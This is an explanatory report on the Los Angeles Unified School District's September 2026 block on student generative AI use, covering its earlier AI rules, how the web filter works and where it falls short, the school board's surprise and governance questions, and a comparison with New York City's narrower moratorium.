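# Los Angeles Unified's September 2026 limits on student AI use and the district's record with education technology

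## What is Los Angeles Unified, and what were its AI rules before September 2026?

The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) runs the public schools of Los Angeles and several neighboring cities. It is the second-largest school system in the United States, after New York City's. On 2 September 2026, LAUSD officials disclosed that they had blocked generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for every student on district laptops and tablets for the 2026-27 school year. New York City announced a narrower ban the same day. Critics, including the education historian Diane Ravitch, say LAUSD has a troubled past with technology that involves mass purchases of devices and alleged payoffs from vendors.

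Voters elect the district's seven-member board of education, with each member from a different part of the district. The board sets policy, is responsible for the budget, and hires and evaluates the superintendent, who runs daily operations with a staff of senior administrators. The Los Angeles Times' *Election results for L.A. Unified School District's board and Measure US* (2024) put the budget at $18.4 billion and the workforce at about 74,000.

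Both the school board and district administrators can set rules for schools. The board votes on resolutions, such as the June 2026 screen-time policy, which limits classroom device use by grade. Administrators issue numbered policy bulletins that tell principals, teachers and students what to do. Most of the district's AI rules before September 2026 came in these bulletins.

### How many students the district has

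Published counts of the district's students range from about 376,000 to more than half a million. In *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*, a story for the local public radio newsroom LAist, Dale estimated that the September block affected 378,000 students. *The AI policies at the nation's largest school districts* (2026), Creative Collaboration's repost of a Mashable article from that April, gives "more than 376,000." The Los Angeles Times figure from 2024 was about 420,000. In *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, published by Tech Policy Press on 31 August, Mills Rodrigo (2026) wrote that the district serves over half a million students, but used 378,000 in another article there five days later.

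None of these reports specifies which students its count includes. The large gap is most likely due to charter schools, which are publicly funded but separately managed. The figures near 378,000 would then cover the schools LAUSD runs, and the totals above 500,000 would add students at independent charter schools within the district's borders, and perhaps adult learners. This is an inference, though it would fit a gap of more than 120,000. If it is correct, the smaller figure is the right one for the moratorium, because independent charter schools generally buy and manage their own computers, and a block on district devices would not affect them.

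The figures differ partly because they come from different dates. Enrollment is falling, and ABC7's *Eyewitness Newsmakers* (2026), an August interview with the new superintendent, listed the decline among the challenges he faces. But a drop from 420,000 to 378,000 would mean losing a tenth of all students in about two years, which is steep enough to suggest that those two counts also differ in what they include.

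### Two terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types in. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, explained that this software uses patterns in existing data to predict and produce new output, while older software would copy or sort existing data. Blume added that it can give wrong answers or write a student's entire paper.

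A one-to-one program gives every student a laptop or tablet instead of having students share devices. The district owns the devices and controls their software. This matters for AI policy because administrators can remotely change what hundreds of thousands of students can open.

### From the ChatGPT block to a conditional yes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the fall of 2022, and Los Angeles Unified blocked it that December. New York City did the same in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Many school officials expected students to use the chatbot mainly to cheat.

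The early bans were short-lived. New York's schools chancellor had come to accept the technology by May 2023. In August 2023 Alberto Carvalho, then the Los Angeles superintendent, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. The district issued its written rule about six weeks later.

LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023), a bulletin dated 9 October 2023, is the general agreement that students, parents and employees sign before they go online at school. It goes back to a January 2002 board rule, adopted to comply with a federal law on children's internet access. The October bulletin replaced a version issued only two weeks earlier, on 25 September. The stated reasons for the change were to address AI tools and to have users acknowledge that they had received a district device. The new version defines generative AI broadly,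 as tools that create text, images, video, audio, computer code or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts.

For students, the substance is in a form that they initial section by section and sign, with a parent's or guardian's signature underneath. Schools have to hand out and collect the forms every year, before they let anyone onto the network. Several of the promises concern AI directly:

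- A student under 13 agrees: "I will not use social media or artificial intelligence tools."
- Students of any age agree to keep personal information, their own or anyone else's, out of the prompts they give to AI.
- They agree to cite AI as a source when they use it.

Students also make two older promises on the form that affect AI use. They agree to use only software the district has authorized and not to try to get around its filters. The agreement applies to district devices even at home, and to a student's own laptop or phone when it is on the district's network. A student who breaks the agreement can lose network access and, in serious cases, be suspended or expelled.

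The cutoff is based on age rather than grade, so a typical seventh-grade class would have had students on both sides of it. The bulletin gives no reason for choosing 13, but the number probably comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the bulletin lists as one of its legal authorities. That federal law restricts what online services may collect from children under 13.

The written enforcement rules were also fairly weak. The form describes technical filtering only for material that is obscene, pornographic or harmful to minors. For AI, the 2023 text relies on a child's initials and a parent's signature. Schools may have blocked particular AI sites for younger students, but the bulletin did not require them to.

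Under the heading "Authority," the district describes the bulletin as a policy of the superintendent, and the chief information officer issued it. LAUSD's administrators therefore first wrote AI into the student agreement, working under a board rule then more than twenty years old. This matters for the later argument over who had the power to impose the moratorium.

The district issued a bulletin with more detailed guidance in April 2024. Staff and students could use only district-approved tools, which the district screened for data privacy problems, and teachers needed a parent's consent before using certain apps with students. The bulletin prohibited putting confidential information or copyrighted material into AI tools. It also required users to check the output themselves, since these tools produce false information and can reproduce bias. The district had launched its own chatbot, Ed,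 only weeks before the bulletin, and shut it down about three months after the launch.

### The rule in force until summer 2026

By the 2025-26 school year, these rules together let students use generative AI if they were at least 13, had completed required instruction in digital citizenship (the schools' term for behaving honestly and safely online), and had reviewed the responsible use policy. They could use only approved tools. A district spokesperson described these conditions to K-12 Dive, a trade news site, in September 2026, just after the moratorium replaced them. Dale gives much the same account and adds that students had to be under school supervision when they used AI.

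The sources differ slightly on whether the lessons were required. The spokesperson said they were, while the Mashable article describes an annual digital citizenship course that the district "recommended" as of September 2025. The October 2023 bulletin and its student form don't mention a course; students only promise to practice good digital citizenship. The district most likely added the lessons later, through another document. The age limit is better documented, since it appears in the 2023 form, a September 2025 Los Angeles Times report and the spokesperson's account a year after that.

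LAUSD had specific rules on AI before the moratorium. They appear in its 2023 bulletin, and the spokesperson described a working version of them. Mills Rodrigo reported on 5 September 2026 that the district had passed screen-time limits that summer but "did not previously issue specific rules on AI." That is wrong as a statement about the district's whole record, and Mills Rodrigo's own article of 31 August had covered the April 2024 guidelines and the ban for under-13s.

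The sentence is accurate on a narrower reading. The screen-time resolution that the board passed in June 2026 created a committee to recommend an AI policy but, as Dale confirms, put no limits on student AI use. So the elected board had not set specific AI rules that summer, although the administration had had written rules for almost three years.

The mistake is easy to make because the rules were hard to find. In the 31 August article, Mills Rodrigo noted that the age limit and the signature requirement did not seem to be on the district's website. An AI task force had drafted usage policies some months before Ed's launch, but those had disappeared from the site by April 2026, according to Creative Collaboration. A parent who wanted to know whether a 14-year-old could use a chatbot for an essay would have had to piece together the answer from a signature form, a staff bulletin and newspaper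 stories.

The old policy already barred children under 13 from using AI tools. They fill kindergarten through sixth grade and part of seventh, roughly half of a school system that ends at twelfth grade. On paper, then, the moratorium took access away from perhaps half of the 378,000 students it covers. The number who had finished the lessons and were using an approved tool would be smaller still. For younger children, the change was in enforcement, with software now blocking what a signed promise had ruled out before.

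### The main people

- Alberto Carvalho was superintendent from 2022 until June 2026. He came to Los Angeles after leading the Miami-Dade County schools in Florida, and the board later extended his contract by four years, as LAist's *LAUSD board renews Superintendent Alberto Carvalho's contract* reported. He went on leave in February 2026 amid an FBI investigation. His resignation took effect on 21 June, the date the board gave in LAUSD's *Statement from the Los Angeles Unified Board of Education (6-22-26)* (2026).
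- Andrés Chait leads the district as of December 2026. Articles from the first half of the year call him acting superintendent, which was accurate then, since he filled in while Carvalho was on leave. The board gave him the permanent job on 24 June by a unanimous vote in closed session, according to ABC7's *LAUSD names Andrés Chait as new superintendent after Carvalho's resignation* (2026). Chait has spent three decades in the district. He started as a kindergarten teacher and later became a principal and then chief of school operations.
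- Nick Melvoin represents District 4, which includes West Hollywood and some of the beach cities. He is one of three board members on the Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee, the body that the June resolution created.
- Kelly Gonez represents District 6, in the east San Fernando Valley, and chairs that committee. Gonez and Melvoin were both up for re-election in the June 2026 primary. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD school board incumbents poised for victory in early 2026 primary results*, had both of them on course to keep their seats.

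## What did the district block in September 2026, and can the block work?

The district blocked generative AI for students in every grade on the laptops and tablets it owns. The block probably works well against standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have their own websites and apps. It works less well against AI features inside software that students need for class, and it doesn't affect phones at home.

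### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium applies only to district devices. Pia Sadaqatmal, the district's chief academic officer, said LAUSD did not yet have a policy on what students do on other devices, Blume reported. Teachers can still use AI on district devices, so students may well get quizzes or reading passages written with a chatbot's help.

Officials said district software stops students from opening any website or app in the category of AI tools, Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. That should include ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the main Gemini site.

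It is less clear whether the block covers the AI helpers inside Google's school software. These include the Gemini tab in Google Classroom (where teachers post assignments) and the buttons in Docs, Sheets and Slides that draft text or make images. Officials told the AI committee that all generative AI was inaccessible on district devices, which should include these helpers, but neither Blume nor Dale mentions them by name.

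The end date is also vague. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions apply for the 2026-27 school year, while the district reviews how AI is useful in teaching and what safeguards it needs. Blume also reported that the moratorium was for the current school year, but added that officials had told the committee the tools would be unavailable "until further notice." The committee is due to send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year, and the last meeting on its September calendar is 7 April 2027. None of these accounts gives a date when the block ends automatically. If the board acts on the recommendations in the spring, new rules would most likely start in the fall of 2027.

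### Google search, before and after November

Google's search engine has two generative AI features. AI Overviews are short answers that appear above the list of links. AI Mode is a chatbot inside the search page, where the user can ask follow-up questions.

The district at first removed only the chatbot. Jack Kelanic, its chief information officer, said in November that LAUSD had turned off AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year. It left the summaries on and told students not to interact with them, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). That instruction was close to useless, since a student has read the summary before deciding whether to interact with it.

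The summaries then disappeared from district devices in mid-November with no announcement, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey's *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Members of Schools Beyond Screens, the parent and teacher group behind the screen-time policy, spoke at an AI committee meeting on Friday, 13 November, and the summaries were gone by Monday. The group asked parents to film their children's laptop screens to make sure, and then got confirmation from the district. Officials confirmed the change publicly on 18 November, according to KFI AM 640's *LAUSD Disables Google AI Overviews, Reviews Google Search* (2026).

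The district called the suspension temporary but did not say how long it would last. Staff keep their access to AI Mode. The suspension appears to be the only change to the moratorium's scope between September and early December, and September reports that the summaries are still visible are now out of date.

It is hard to judge how much students could have done with the summaries before then. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, reported in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments in a test. But the test covered AI Mode as well as the summaries (AI Overviews). Education Week (2026) attributed the homework answers to AI Mode, which Los Angeles students had already lost, so students with only the summaries had a weaker tool than the testers did.

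### How the block works

The main tool is Lightspeed, a web filter that district leaders named in Dale's report. Such a filter looks up each address a student tries to open in a list of sites that its maker has sorted into categories. If the district has blocked the site's category, the student sees a notice instead of the page. Lightspeed runs on the district's Chromebooks, and David Cooper, the senior director of information technology, said tablets have a comparable tool.

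Douglas Le, who was interim chief information officer in September, said the same software records app use "to the second." The district plans to show this information to families, teachers and the board.

A category filter blocks only the sites on its list, and new AI sites appear constantly. Lightspeed Systems advertises automatic detection of AI tools as they emerge on its sales page, *AI governance*. This may be true, but it is the vendor's own claim, and the district doesn't seem to have published figures on how many AI sites get through.

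AI is harder to block on sites that students also need for other work. The district could remove the AI button in Google Docs by blocking Docs, but then nobody could write an essay there. For software like this, the district depends mostly on controls that the vendor provides. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* describes one, a setting in the administrator's console that turns Gemini in Classroom on or off for students.

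Google changed the default for that switch just before the moratorium became public. In a notice dated 4 August, Google (2026) said the Gemini tab in Classroom was on by default for students of all ages, unless their district had already turned it off. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, added that the tab only reached districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. LAUSD had let older students use approved AI tools until that summer. If Gemini was one of them, district staff would have had to turn the tab off.

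Other companies' products need less work from the district, by Jiang's account:

- Microsoft's Copilot arrives switched off for school accounts. An administrator can turn it on for students who are at least 13, and younger students can't have it at all.
- OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but it runs on personal accounts. The district has no switch for it and has to rely on the filter.
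- Anthropic bars minors from Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers.

Google's search engine had no such switch for its summaries, but Los Angeles still got rid of them. Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues had already removed students' ability to converse with Google's search chatbot on school devices. So Common Sense Media went too far when it wrote that nobody, including administrators, could turn off the AI in Google search, and so did Education Week when it described AI Mode in July as a feature that can't be disabled.

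The district has not explained how it did this. Google offers no setting that removes AI Overviews, so the district probably used a third-party filter. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reached this conclusion, and Ortutay and colleagues also thought it likely. Fairfax County in Virginia wrote its own browser plug-ins to remove the summaries. TechSpot pointed out that such workarounds depend on how Google builds its results pages. If Google rearranged the page, the summaries could come back until someone updated the filter.

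### District accounts on personal computers

Reports differ on what happens when a student signs in to a district account on a family-owned computer. Dale wrote that the software still blocks AI. Blume, citing Le, wrote that the district can track the activity, but did not mention blocking. Both reporters were paraphrasing officials, and the district doesn't seem to have published a clear answer.

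The two versions are compatible, because a filter that blocks pages normally also keeps a log. Dale's version also fits how school accounts usually work in Google's Chrome browser. When a student signs in to Chrome itself with a school account, the school's settings and filter can load into that browser profile, even on a home computer. They don't affect other browsers on the same computer, or Chrome once the student switches to a personal profile. So the district probably does block AI on personal computers, but only inside a Chrome profile that the student can leave at any time.

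### One essay on three devices

Under the old rules, a tenth-grader of 15 or 16 could have used an approved chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War.

On district laptops, ChatGPT is now blocked and AI Mode is missing from Google. In September, a student who searched Google for an essay question could still have seen an AI-written explanation above the links. Since mid-November, students have seen only the links. Some of those may lead to pages written partly or entirely by AI, and Klein noted that websites do not always label such material.

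When a student uses the district login on a personal laptop, the filter probably still blocks ChatGPT in that browser profile, and the district may have a record of the attempt. But the student can open another browser and sign in to a personal ChatGPT account. No district policy on AI forbids this at home. At school, though, the responsible use agreement also covers a student's own laptop when it is on the district's network.

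A student can ask a chatbot for a complete draft on a phone at home, where neither the district's filter nor its policy applies, then paste the draft into a Google document and open it on the district laptop the next morning. A web filter controls which sites open but can't detect where a paragraph came from, so catching the student is up to the teacher.

Many students are in this last position. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, whose school has Gemini turned off, told Jiang that nearly all of his students could already use it on their smartphones. That is one school in another state, but there is little reason to expect Los Angeles teenagers to differ much. The moratorium can therefore keep AI out of most work students do in class on district devices. It has much less effect on homework, except for students who have no device of their own. Those students lose access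 to AI that their classmates still have.

### AI inside ordinary software

A complete block may not be possible, even on a district laptop. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who studies AI, told Klein that schools can't simply turn generative AI off. Canva and PowerPoint, which students use to make presentations, now use it to suggest images and layouts. Some predictive text, the feature that offers to finish a sentence, also runs on it.

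A filter that only checks a site's category could miss Google Lens, which can answer questions about whatever is on the screen without the student visiting a chatbot's website. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A’s* (2025), which opened with a high school English teacher in LAUSD, reported teachers' complaints about Lens. Some said such tools had made it impossible to enforce honesty in the classroom.

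Companies also keep adding features. Tammy Wincup, chief executive of Securly, which sells online safety services to schools, told Jiang that administrators were playing "whack-a-mole" with Gemini because it turns up in so many places. Securly has an interest in making the problem look hard, but Google's changes in August support her point.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that campaigns for caution about AI in schools, called the idea that a ban is pointless if it can't be complete "a lazy argument." Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, thought districts could turn off the most troubling parts of student software, but would rather have schools or communities decide than a very large district.

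These positions are closer than they look, because Lee also said that districts announcing a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a math problem. Los Angeles can block most of those on its own devices, but it can't realistically guarantee that AI-generated text or images will never reach a student's screen. The officials' phrase "all generative AI tools" therefore overstates what the filter can block.

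A published list of allowed and blocked features would help with borderline cases. Lee expected teachers, students and parents to keep running into tools that nobody had in mind when the district wrote its policy. One example is the Canva feature that generates slide layouts for students. The district's 2023 bulletin defines generative AI broadly enough to include it, but the moratorium seems very unlikely to have been aimed at slide layouts.

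### Students who rely on these tools

The district does not appear to have published any exceptions to the moratorium, whether for students with disabilities, English learners or computer science courses. New York's moratorium has exceptions. Klein reported that some translation and text-to-speech apps now use generative AI, so the Los Angeles rule, read strictly, would take away tools that some students need to follow a lesson.

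Federal law probably limits how strict the district can be with students with disabilities. Schools have to provide the assistive technology that a student's individual education plan calls for, even if the product has added an AI feature. The district may be dealing with these cases one at a time. English learners and computer science students have no equivalent guarantee of a particular tool.

Exceptions would not be difficult to set up. Lightspeed advertises that its software can apply separate rules to each grade, campus or classroom, and that teachers can allow an AI tool during a lesson. LAUSD may not have bought or turned on all of these features, but a block with no exceptions still looks like a policy choice rather than a limit of the software.

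### Google's plan for January

Clancy also argued that restrictions push technology companies to remove their worst features. Google's actions in November partly support this. On 3 November, the company reversed its August decision and said it would turn Gemini off for school students until administrators turned it on, according to the Associated Press' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). But it applied the same rule to its search engine and offered no version of search without AI.

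Starting in January 2027, school districts won't be able to get Google search without AI Mode and AI Overviews. Google clarified in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) that districts can still use search with Gemini and Gemini Notebook turned off. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools use search without AI Mode and AI Overviews.

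LAUSD can therefore keep most of its moratorium in January without losing anything from Google, and only search is in dispute. The district could turn Google search on and use its filter to remove the AI, if Google allows this and the filter keeps working. Or it could move students to another search engine. Kelanic told the AI committee that the district could change its default "literally overnight," and the audience applauded. Other search engines also show AI summaries, so the district would need one that lets it turn them off. In late November it was still reviewing whether to keep Google search.

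## Who made the decision, and why was the school board surprised?

Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority. The elected school board had voted in June 2026 to limit screen time and set up a committee on AI, but had not voted to block AI. Members of that committee learned of the block at their first meeting, on 2 September. The administrators probably had the power to act, but the June vote is a weak justification because its limits did not yet apply to the older students who lost access to AI.

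### The parents' campaign and the April resolution

Schools Beyond Screens started in 2025, when Los Angeles parents began speaking at board meetings and collecting petition signatures, according to LAist's *LAUSD's youngest students will start a screen-free school year*. Lila Byock founded the group, which parents and teachers lead. The group wanted the district to limit the time students spend on its devices.

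The board had already voted in June 2024 to ban cellphones and social media during the school day, as Leib (2026) noted in *LA school district approves new screen time limits for students*. The ban did not cover district-issued laptops and tablets. LAUSD had moved to give every student a device during the pandemic, and it never set new limits after classrooms reopened.

On 21 April 2026, Nick Melvoin brought the board a resolution on those devices. It passed 6–0 with one recusal, according to Filimianova's *Los Angeles Schools Move to Limit Classroom Screen Time* (2026). Many outlets called the vote unanimous, which is true of the members who voted. The recused member was almost certainly Scott Schmerelson, the board president, who also sat out the June vote because he owns stock in Google.

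Melvoin cited studies that link heavy screen use to anxiety, depression, vision problems and poor grades. According to the San Fernando Valley Sun's *LAUSD advances effort to limit students screen time* (2026), he conceded that the proposal looked like a reversal for a district that had relied heavily on laptops. He said the laptops had been a lifeline in 2020, but he was still seeing preschoolers on them all day.

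The resolution ended device use through first grade and gave staff until June to write a policy setting daily and weekly limits on device use for each grade. The policy also had to stop students from using YouTube on their own and encourage work on paper. K-12 Dive reported that schools would move from one-to-one device programs toward shared laptop carts or computer labs in grades 2 to 5. The board also asked for a public report on the district's classroom technology contracts.

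The district's April announcement, *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin's Resolution*, mentions AI only once, in a statement from Kelly Gonez, a co-sponsor of the resolution. She looked forward to "continued conversations on artificial intelligence" and other issues, so at least one co-sponsor saw AI as a subject for later.

### The screen-time policy of June 2026

Staff showed the board a draft on 19 May. It set firm daily limits on screen use only through fifth grade. For older students, it recommended 60 to 120 minutes a day in middle school and 90 to 180 in high school, according to EdCal's *LAUSD considers limiting student screen use by grade spans*.

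The version that the board adopted on 23 June was stricter. Melvoin won an amendment that lowered the limits for several grades and divided them by subject from sixth grade up. Dale and Yu (2026) listed the final figures:

| Grades | Maximum time on district devices | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1 | None | August 2026 |
| 2 and 3 | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week, including homework | November 2026 |
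| 4 and 5 | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week, including homework | November 2026 |
| 6 to 8 | 60 minutes per subject per week, and no more than 360 a week in total, including homework | January 2027 |
| 9 to 12 | 90 minutes per subject per week, and no more than 600 a week in total | January 2027 |

Leib gave the same limits per subject and the same dates, and added that the high school limit includes homework too.

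The weekly totals work out to 72 minutes per school day in middle school and 120 in high school. Both fall within the ranges in the May draft, but they are now maximums. Melvoin's reason for counting by subject was that a student may have five or six teachers, who can't easily divide one daily allowance. For a high school student with six subjects, the subject limits add up to 540 minutes a week, so the 600-minute total only restricts students taking seven or more.

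The policy also bars elementary and middle school students from using the devices at lunch or recess, except for school-approved work. The district has to block YouTube, social media and streaming sites unless a teacher approves them. Families who want a device at home have to ask for one. An early version of LAist's June story said parents could opt out, but the later version, *New LAUSD screen time rules*, says they must opt in, as does LAist's July guide for parents.

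Courses that depend on computers, such as computer science, graphic design and yearbook, can exceed the limits, as can district and state tests. Students with disabilities can use devices as much as they need. Students at the district's Virtual Academy are exempt from the ban in the early grades.

The board's vice president, Rocío Rivas, voted for the policy but warned that schools might count minutes instead of looking at what students learn. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board she feared the children would lose tools that help them read. Board staff answered that a student of any age could still borrow a device. The district's analysts saw a risk to the neediest students. They also noted research showing that devices alone do not improve academic results, and that children need an adult to supervise them.

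Starting in May, the district collected feedback from nearly 19,000 people before the vote. They most often mentioned students' focus and attention, followed by mental health, online safety and privacy.

Schools Beyond Screens had also asked for a moratorium on AI until a committee could give guidance, Dale and Yu reported. The board created the committee but did not impose the moratorium, so the old AI rule for students 13 and over stayed in place.

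### Between the vote and the first meeting

Three weeks before classes began on 12 August, superintendent Andrés Chait said at a news conference that the screen-time changes would take time and that the district would make them "methodically and transparently." The youngest students lost their devices on the first day, and everyone else was to follow in stages.

Officials have not given a date for the AI decision. If the whole block began when Google's AI Mode was turned off at the start of the school year, it had been in place for about three weeks before the board heard of it.

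The public description of the rules did not change during those weeks. On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) gave the age-13 rule as current policy. Anya Meksin, deputy director of Schools Beyond Screens, told Dale that this policy "needs to be discarded completely." On the morning of the meeting, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026) still reported the same rule.

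The district's own presentation for the committee may have added to the confusion. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, it listed the age or grade at which to introduce AI as a question LAUSD still needed to answer, along with how the district would know whether AI was improving teaching and learning. These are sensible questions for a long-term policy, but someone who had read only the reported questions could easily have assumed that nothing had changed yet.

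### The meeting of 2 September

The committee met from 10 a.m. to noon in the board room at district headquarters, according to the board's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* page (2026). Its three members are Gonez, Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin, who represents South Los Angeles and part of the South Bay. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, and Douglas Le, then the interim head of technology, told them that no student could use generative AI on a district device.

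Gonez said that "even as a board member" she had expected the previous year's policy to apply. Blume reported that she later said, smiling, "Breaking news here in the committee." She told Dale that she largely agreed with limiting students' access but did not expect the pause to last forever.

Melvoin did not object to the moratorium either, but he said that, judging by the faces in the room, hardly anyone knew of it, and that the district should publicize it. He also noted that the decision "didn't really come from the board" and said he was "of two minds" about that.

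Members of Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium, but one was already in place, so some changed their speeches at the podium. Sandra Martinez Roe began to say that the group was asking the district to act, then stopped and thanked it instead. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, set aside her prepared statement and said that LAUSD had "made history again." She credited the staff with listening to the evidence and said that "perhaps our work here is done." The group returned to the committee in November to complain about the AI summaries in Google search.

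In a statement to K-12 Dive, Byock called the Los Angeles and New York decisions proof that people can "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence." Her group's campaign very likely mattered, since it helped bring about the screen-time policy that administrators then relied on. How much it influenced the AI decision is harder to tell. The administrators had not told the group about the moratorium, which suggests they were not trying to satisfy it.

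### The reasons officials gave

Sadaqatmal called AI "an emerging technology" and told Dale that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decision. She said the district would adapt as needed. The spokesperson who answered K-12 Dive cited the district's review of classroom uses and safeguards. Blume reported that administrators had also acted in the spirit of complying with the board's June vote.

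These reasons explain why a district might be cautious, but not why LAUSD changed its policy that summer. AI was already an emerging technology in 2023, when the district wrote rules that let teenagers use it. In the accounts by Blume, Dale and K-12 Dive, officials did not cite a particular incident, a new study or a failure of the old rule.

Google may have forced the decision when it changed Gemini's default setting in Classroom in August. LAUSD staff would have had to check their settings just before school opened, and switching everything off is the simplest choice when nobody has decided what to allow. This is a guess, and officials have not given it as a reason.

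Blume attributed the moratorium to "senior district administrators," and neither he nor Dale named the person who ordered it. Sadaqatmal and Le explained the decision to the committee, but that doesn't mean either of them made it alone. As superintendent, Chait is responsible for what the staff does, but it is unclear from the September reports whether he personally approved the moratorium.

### What the June vote allowed

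The screen-time policy limits how long students use a device but has few rules about what they do on it, except for video, social media and games. An eighth-grader who spends 20 minutes a week with an approved chatbot in science class would be well within the 60 minutes allowed for the subject. A student who reads a novel on a district laptop for two hours would break the limit without using AI. So a vote to reduce screen time is not necessarily a vote against AI.

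How much the vote adds depends on the student's age:

- Students through first grade have no district devices in class, apart from the exceptions, so they have no AI there either. For them the June vote settled the matter.
- Most students from second grade to sixth are under 13, and the 2023 agreement already barred them from AI tools.
- Students of 13 and over could use approved tools under the old rule. Their screen-time limits do not start until January 2027, and those limits would still leave room for AI.

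Only the last group lost a permission in September, and the June vote supports restricting that group the least. The link between the vote and the moratorium is weaker still because the board's policy exempts computer science classes and students with disabilities, while the district has published no exceptions to the moratorium. If administrators were following the spirit of the June vote, they went further than the board did.

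The committee is another reason to doubt that the vote covered AI. After hearing parents ask for a moratorium, the board chose to have three of its members study the subject first, so Melvoin could fairly conclude that the board meant to decide this itself. But creating a committee does not prevent the existing rules from changing while it works. Someone still had to decide how to run the devices in the meantime, including whether to leave AI on for a year.

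The district's earlier AI rules support the administrators' authority better than the June vote does. LAUSD's staff wrote those rules, which let students use only district-approved tools. If staff can approve a chatbot, they can presumably withdraw the approval, and withdrawing it from every chatbot has much the same effect as the moratorium. No board member seems to have argued that the staff lacked this power. In August, the US Department of Education also called limits on school devices a local decision, though this does not settle whether the board or its staff should make it.

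The board sets policy and employs the superintendent, so it can still overrule them. It does not appear to have voted since September to confirm or cancel the moratorium. There has been little pressure to vote, since Gonez and Melvoin are both content with the substance.

Melvoin's discomfort is still reasonable. The screen-time limits went through two public votes, a published draft and about a month of public comment, and Rivas and Garcia could object on the record when the board voted. Nobody outside the administration had that chance with the AI limits. A parent who thinks a 16-year-old should learn to use these tools at school had no meeting to attend before the district blocked them.

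Supporters of the moratorium also have a reason to want a board vote, because a resolution would be harder to undo quietly. Officials have described the block as lasting for this school year, but administrators who can impose it without asking the board can presumably lift it early the same way.

### Why nobody told the board

The September reports include no explanation from the administrators for their silence. The administrators most likely saw the block as one of many technical settings in a rushed rollout, not as a new policy.

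The rollout was rushed. Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026) described Los Angeles as unique in its speed among the many districts passing similar limits. The board adopted the policy seven weeks before classes began, when most teachers were away. Stephanie Levinson, who was about to teach a combined first- and second-grade class at San Fernando Elementary, told LAist in July that she had received no further guidance since the vote. Under the policy, her second-graders could use a device for up to 20 minutes a day and her first-graders not at all.

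The district's leadership was also changing. The June vote fell between Carvalho's resignation and Chait's permanent appointment, and the head of technology was an interim appointee. This turnover makes an unannounced change to a web filter easy to understand, but the failure to tell Gonez before she opened a public meeting on that subject is harder to excuse.

### The AI committee's work so far

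The district told K-12 Dive that the committee is to recommend guardrails and procedures for students' future use of AI to the full board by the end of the 2026-27 school year. This wording implies that students will regain some access. Gonez has described two goals, protecting students' health and development and preparing them for life after graduation. Meksin wants the district to first ask whether these tools have any educational benefit at all.

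The committee's work goes beyond students. At the first meeting, Ortiz Franklin said she looked forward to helpful uses of AI, such as an application that would help parents understand the district's budget. The moratorium would allow this because it covers only students.

In September the committee had five more meetings on its calendar, all on Wednesdays: 21 October, 9 December, 20 January, 3 March and 7 April. It later added a meeting on Friday, 13 November, at which parents complained about Google's AI summaries. The reason was probably Google's new terms for school search. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district was already reviewing those terms by 9 November.

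Parents could complain to the committee, and their complaint seems to have got the summaries removed quickly. But as in September, the public learned of the new restriction only after it took effect.

On 16 November, Yu (2026) reported in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* that the district would survey parents, students and staff to help it decide how schools should use AI. The survey gives families who disagree with the moratorium some of the say they did not have in the summer. As with the 19,000 responses on screen time, though, the answers may come mostly from people who already feel strongly. The committee can use the survey to learn what families want, but not whether students learn more with AI or without it.

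## How do the Los Angeles limits compare with New York City's?

Los Angeles blocked AI for students in every grade, while New York suspended it only through eighth grade. But most New York high school students can't use AI in class this year either. The clearer difference is that New York published its rules and exceptions, and is letting a small group of teenagers use AI while it studies the results.

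### What New York suspended

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels announced New York City's policy on 2 September, eight days before classes began. For the 2026-27 school year, it suspends students' direct use of generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number of students affected at nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of enrollment. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

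Some of the AI in New York classrooms arrived as part of reading and math software that schools already used. Mamdani said the city would disable the AI in more than 38 such programs or drop them. His education adviser, Ailish Brady, said schools will have to stop using any product whose AI can't be turned off, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

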